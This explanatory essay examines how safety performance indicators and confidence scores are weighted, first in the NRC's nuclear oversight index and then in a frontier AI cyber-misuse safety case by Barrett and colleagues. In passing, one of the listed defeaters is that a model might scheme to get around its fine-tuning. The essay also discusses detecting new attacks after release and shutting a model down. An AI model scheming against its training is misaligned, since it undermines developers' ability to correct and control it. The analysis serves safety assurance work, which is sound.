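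Millstone 2 shows how good results for some pumps can mask a weakness in another. After the turbine-driven pump failed in September 2000, both the old indicator and the inspectors gave a white result. The MSPI was green, at about −0.4 per million years, because two motor-driven pumps in the same system had spent less time out of service than their baseline. The researchers wrote that this was "exactly as intended". Letting the pumps offset each other makes sense for estimating total risk, since they do the same job, but it makes less sense for finding out which pump needs attention.

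Part of the baseline came from each plant's own planned maintenance in 1999 to 2001, and Millstone 2's baselines were higher than the industry average, though within the normal range. A plant could therefore earn credit by improving on its own mediocre record and use that credit to offset a failure.

Inspectors also had to find what the index could not measure, such as faults in pipes, conditions that routine tests do not reveal, and several components failing at once. Between 2000 and 2002, inspectors made six white findings for the relevant systems at the trial plants. Four concerned problems outside the index's scope.

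### Models, data and effort

The weights depend on the accuracy of the PRA used to calculate them. When NRC staff compared the plants' models with their own, they found large differences in the importance of individual components. After a major effort to resolve these differences, the two sets of weights agreed within a factor of two on average, and the larger index values generally agreed within a factor of three. A factor of three can move an index value from 0.5 per million years, which is green, to 1.5, which is white. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the staff had changed some of their models to match the plants', using assumptions that the NRC's own modeling guidelines would not have allowed.

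Plants have a reason to prefer low weights. In a paper on PRA quality, the NRC worried about modeling choices that artificially lower the importance of a system covered by the MSPI. Parry's *Recommendations of the MSPI PRA Quality Task Group* describes a group that began work in October 2004 to decide how good a plant's PRA had to be for use in the index.

A poor baseline can distort the score even if the weights are right. The first draft of the method used failure rates that were supposed to describe 1995 to 1997 but came from the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s, when equipment failed more often. Those rates implied 177 failures at the trial plants over three years, but the plants had 72, so nearly every plant would have looked better than normal. The NRC's revised rates implied 83.5 failures. Plants also made simple reporting errors; one seems to have entered the same failure in all 12 quarters.

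Adding up separate contributions also underestimates the risk when related equipment gets worse at the same time. If an accident requires two generators to fail independently and both failure probabilities double, the risk becomes four times as high. The MSPI formula adds one increase for each generator, so its result is only three times the original risk.

The researchers acknowledged that the index took plants much more effort and was harder to follow than the old indicator. Under the draft rules, some plants would have had to monitor as many as 46 valves, though the NRC had expected about 20. The researchers suggested letting plants leave out valves with a Birnbaum importance below 1 per million years, but warned that with too few valves the index could turn white after a few failures. Readers can easily check that a system was out of service 3% of the time, but to check an MSPI value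 they need the plant's weights, baselines and three years of data. Explaining why the index is still green after six generator failures takes several paragraphs.

### The index in 2025 and 2026

The edition of the technical basis that took effect in January 2025 still included the index in the NRC's oversight, but the industry wants to drop it. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement*, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, had earlier suggested revising or replacing it. In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight. The NRC later reported to its commissioners that its staff had begun their review with the performance indicators.

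NEI had submitted a paper recommending that the NRC eliminate the MSPI, according to *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026). At the April 2026 meeting, the NRC only acknowledged receiving the paper. The agency had already replaced its plan for a comprehensive review of the indicators with case-by-case reviews.

The NRC is also cutting back the inspections that cover what the index leaves out. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total reduction in routine inspection hours at 38%, including some security changes that were still proposals, and cites the industry's improved performance as one reason. Benney adds that from July 2026 inspectors would check how effective maintenance is as part of other inspections instead of under a separate procedure. Better performance may well justify less inspection, but a green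 MSPI is a poor argument for it because the index never covered most of what inspectors had rated white in the trial.

### Using the method without decades of data

The revised failure rates came from a database covering 103 plants. A company with a new kind of vehicle or software has no comparable record of how often each assumption in its safety case turns out to be false, so precise weights would be guesses. The method does not transfer easily even within the nuclear industry. The NRC's *Mitigating Systems Performance Indicators for New Reactor* (2016) concludes that the index would need changes to work for the AP1000, a reactor with passive safety systems, because it was built around active mechanical equipment such as pumps and valves. Assumptions about training data or pedestrians differ from that equipment even more than passive safety systems do.

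The Maintenance Rule's sorting method requires less information. For each leaf, engineers can suppose it is false and check whether the risk would at least double. They need a rough model of what would happen next, but not the probability that the leaf is false, which is usually the hardest number to find. The method produces a group of leaves that need good SPIs instead of a percentage.

The backstop also works well in safety cases where failures can be counted, because the safety case often already states how many to expect. Koopman's car computer fails every ten minutes. A risk model might give those failures a low weight because a second computer takes over, but they would exceed any reasonable limit within hours. Engineers would then investigate without having to agree first on how dangerous the failures were. The backstop is less useful for an assumption such as that the training data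 is representative, which can become false without producing anything to count.

Weighted coverage can also mask a serious gap, even though it has no negative terms. If one leaf carries 20% of the risk and has no SPI, and every other leaf has a perfect SPI, the score is still 80%. A team that reports weighted coverage should also report the detection power for each of its most critical leaves, so that readers can see any zeros.

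## A frontier AI cyber-misuse case: weighting claims by confidence

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no risk model or failure records like the nuclear industry's, so they have to rely mostly on judgment to weight the claims in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such judgments into numbers for an argument about cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Their numbers measure confidence, the probability that a claim is true.

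### An argument from inability

In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) provides a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists ways the model might help an attacker, designs test tasks that resemble them, and uses the model's results as evidence. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to need other arguments, for example about their control over a model, as models became more capable.

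Tests can't cover a type of attack that nobody has seen yet. For those attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, and Barrett and colleagues expanded that part with invented details. They claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim has three leaves:

- Incident monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
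- The developer updates the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

According to another branch, seven days is fast enough because no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection. The two branches don't quite fit together, since an attack can also do damage before anyone detects it.

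Each leaf has a side-claim, an extra condition that must hold for the evidence to count. The evidence for the last leaf is a successful test of the shutdown procedure, and its side-claim is that the test was realistic. A fourth side-claim is that the three steps follow each other without delay. The steps take one, five and one days, so any delay would break the seven-day limit.

The researchers attach two defeaters to this part of the argument. Attackers have kept new types of attack hidden for many weeks, which casts doubt on the first leaf. Managers under pressure to keep the model running might also ignore the shutdown procedure, however well it worked in the test.

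### A panel of language models

In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less from round to round.

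The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. This is a respectable result because the users could draw on more recent news.

The panel then estimated how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold up. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The panel gave 19% to the eighth defeater, that a model would scheme to get around its fine-tuning. Across ten runs of the panel, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. The researchers consider this consistency a strength of the method.

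Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, though. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable but measure nothing. Fifty copies of one model probably share many of the same errors, whatever roles they play. The Metaculus questions also had definite answers, whereas it is unclear what would settle whether "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure". Seven estimates this close together are also little help in deciding which doubt is most serious.

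### From seven judgments to one number

The panel could also estimate confidence in the leaves, but for their main calculation Barrett and colleagues simply assumed the figures.

| Leaf | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Safety case updated within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

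They gave the fourth side-claim 80%. If the judgments are independent, confidence in the seven-day claim is

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80 = 17%

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. The seven doubts here total 150%, so confidence is zero.

To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven judgments. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult for any of them. The seven-day claim is also only a small part of the safety case. With 100 independent judgments at 99.3% each, overall confidence would drop to 50%.

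The product also penalizes thorough arguments, because every added claim that is less than certain lowers it. If engineers split a leaf with 90% confidence into three parts and gave each part 90%, their confidence in the whole leaf would fall to 73%. They should be more confident in the narrower claims, but they would need about 96.5% confidence in each to keep the leaf at 90%. How finely they split claims therefore distorts this score as well as counted coverage.

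Barrett and colleagues conclude that the absolute figures do not reliably measure confidence in the overall argument, but they consider the figures useful for comparing versions of an argument.

### Which doubt to investigate first

One such comparison is between defeaters. Barrett and colleagues would start with any that challenge the argument's logic or could force a major redesign. They rank the rest with a score, which with equal weights is

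score = (probability that the defeater holds up + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

They rate each input from 0 to 1. Refuting the doubt about hidden attacks would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, and refuting the doubt about managers would raise it to 20%. With the researchers' illustrative figures for probability and effort, the scores are

Hidden attacks: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38

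Managers who ignore the procedure: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

The developer should therefore look into hidden attacks first, which seems sensible. However, the formula is flawed because it adds the probability and the gain. A defeater with a probability of 0.8, an effort of 0.5 and no effect on confidence would score 1.6 and rank first. Multiplying the two would rank it last. Barrett and colleagues note that the gains are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and they advise teams to test how much the ranking depends on the weights.

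The score also has no term for harm. A defeater that could lead to a few stolen passwords would rank the same as one that could lead to a blackout, if the probability, effort and gain in confidence were equal.

### A bad proof among good ones

Multiplying confidence can give absurdly low results, while averaging can give results that are too high. Graydon and Holloway show this with a technique that rates how sufficient the evidence is for each hazard and then takes the average. In their example a system has 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the engineers have eliminated 20 of them, and each proof scores 0.8. The evidence for the last hazard scores 0.815. The average is

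(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the proof software for one hazard, so that the proof is worthless and scores only 0.05:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The technique would still accept the argument, because the remaining uncertainty is small compared with the score. But the engineers no longer have real evidence that they have dealt with that hazard. In another version, operating records show one hazard occurring far more often than the safety case allows, and the score is still 0.777. Graydon and Holloway found that six of the twelve techniques they reviewed let good evidence hide missing or contrary evidence. Counted coverage can hide a dangerous unmonitored leaf in the same way.

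Next, they merge the 19 hazards with good proofs into one broad hazard. The evidence is the same, but the average is now

(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

Graydon and Holloway themselves get 0.079 and conclude that the technique would now reject the argument. This looks like a mistake, because dividing by the original 21 hazards instead of three gives 0.079. At 0.555 the remaining uncertainty is only 0.075, so the technique would presumably still accept the argument. Their main objection still holds, since the score fell by 0.21 only because someone changed the list of hazards.

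### The reply from SRI

Barrett and colleagues used formulas from earlier work by Bloomfield and Rushby. In their 2025 report for the research institute SRI, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend those formulas for general use, because they always produce very low confidence in the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a formula based on how the subclaims relate to each other, which they illustrate using three subclaims with confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%.

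| How the subclaims support the main claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It needs all three, and their dependence is unknown | 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 − 2 | At least 55% |
| It needs all three, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| It needs all three, and each is likelier if the earlier ones are true | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | Average | 85% |
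| Each removes doubts about the whole claim, but the doubts overlap completely | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each removes doubts about the whole claim independently | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

The 55% and the 90% are Fréchet bounds, limits that hold however the subclaims depend on each other. If the main claim needs all three subclaims, the worst case is that they never fail together, so the doubts of 10%, 15% and 20% add up to 45% and leave 55% confidence. In the best case, the failures overlap as much as possible and confidence is 80%, the same as for the weakest subclaim. If any one subclaim would be enough, confidence is at least 90%, the same as for the strongest.

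The same three judgments can therefore give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the subclaims relate. An assessor could easily make a bigger error by misjudging that relationship than by misjudging a leaf claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recalculate the cyber example, treating detection, updating and shutdown as a chain in which each step depends on the earlier ones. They get 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 21.8%, but they leave out the fourth side-claim, and including it would bring the figure back to 17%. They call the product exact, which is true only if the 81% and 56% already assume that the earlier steps worked. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability that all three leaves hold could be anywhere from 0% to 48%. Even at 48%, the developer would be more likely than not to miss the seven-day limit.

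In response to the 21-hazard counterexample, they concede that most methods, including their own new formulas, are "not particularly sensitive" to one weak subclaim among many. But they argue that assessors must first check that the argument is sound, which means accepting each claim as true. A claim with 5% confidence would fail this check, and nobody would calculate a score until the engineers had fixed the problem.

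This answers the example as Graydon and Holloway wrote it, since anyone who scored the proof at 0.05 already knew it was worthless. But the check alone catches the bad proof, and it could miss a less obvious weakness. Suppose assessors accept any claim with at least 75% confidence, and the argument has 21 equally weighted claims, 20 at 99% and one at 76%. The average is 97.9%, which hides the 24% chance that the engineers are wrong about one hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to help assessors find such claims, and they can if the assessors look at the individual figures.

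The new method handles another of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples better. When confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, a different technique lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it, so their result would fall below 0.1%.

Neither side has shown how well the new formulas work in practice. Graydon and Holloway wanted researchers to test whether different assessors reach similar figures, whether the result is stable when different engineers write the argument, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples instead.

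### What practitioners do

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, which include safety and security cases. The interviewees' most common methods were peer review, looking for defeaters, and comparing the case with checklists. They mostly preferred qualitative methods. The obstacles they mentioned to assessing confidence included the extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

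Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. The supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the exact split is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Their skepticism suggests that a developer who reported a score based on confidence would have trouble convincing experienced reviewers, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong.

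### Adding SPIs to the cyber argument

A safety case should last from the start of development until the system goes out of service (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Barrett and colleagues suggest that SPIs could update the confidence figures after deployment, but leave this to future research. Their argument is a good test for SPIs because its leaf claims are specific and have time limits. The SPIs in this table are invented.

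| Leaf | Possible SPI | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | Number of new attack types that stayed hidden for more than a day | Attacks that are still hidden |
| Safety case updated within five days | Number of updates that took longer | Quick but careless updates |
| Model offline within one day | Number of shutdown drills that took longer | Managers who hesitate in a real emergency |

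All three leaves are monitored, so counted coverage is 100%. If the four side-claims also count as leaves, coverage is 3/7, or 43%. One of the unmonitored side-claims is that the shutdown test was realistic, and the defeater about managers is a reason to doubt that claim.

The SPI for detection has very little detection power because hidden attacks, which are the reason to doubt the leaf, also delay the SPI's alarm. If an attack stays hidden for six weeks, the alarm comes six weeks late, when much of the damage may be done.

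Barrett and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem. Developers need monitoring because they can't foresee all new types of harm, but for the same reason they can't be sure the monitoring would detect them. The researchers suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing every threat.

### Doubt and harm

Confidence alone can't show which claims most need an SPI, because it leaves out what happens if a claim is false. Here are three claims about a fictitious model, with invented figures:

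| Claim | Chance that it is false | Harm if it is false | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot write convincing phishing emails | 40% | $10 million | $4 million |
| The model cannot carry out a ransomware attack | 20% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| The model cannot break into power grid controls | 2% | $5 billion | $100 million |

The phishing claim ranks first by doubt, the power grid claim by harm, and the ransomware claim by doubt multiplied by harm. Dividing each claim's product by the total of $304 million gives criticality weights of about 1%, 66% and 33%.

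Bloomfield and Rushby include a formula that combines confidence and risk for a whole argument:

risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

where *P* is the confidence that the argument is right. Suppose *P* is 95% and the expected harm is $1 million if the argument is right and $1 billion if it is wrong. The total is about $51 million, and $50 million of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Raising *P* to 99% would cut the total to about $11 million.

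The estimated chance is the weak point in this ranking, because nobody has the data to tell 2% from 10% for a claim like the one about the power grid. If the chance were 10%, the claim's expected harm would be $500 million and it would move to the top of the list. A claim that could lead to a catastrophe therefore deserves a good SPI even if the experts are confident in it. The same is true of the nuclear plant's valve, which had a small share of the risk only because engineers expected it to work.

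The priority also depends on how much harm a timely alarm could prevent. If criminals used the model for ransomware over many months, a developer who noticed the first attacks could prevent most of the harm. An SPI that prevented 80% of it would save an expected $160 million. An attack on the power grid might do nearly all its damage within hours, so an SPI that counted such attacks might prevent only 5% of the harm, an expected saving of $5 million. For that claim, the developer would do better to test the model more thoroughly before release or look for earlier signs, such as users asking the model detailed questions about grid control systems.
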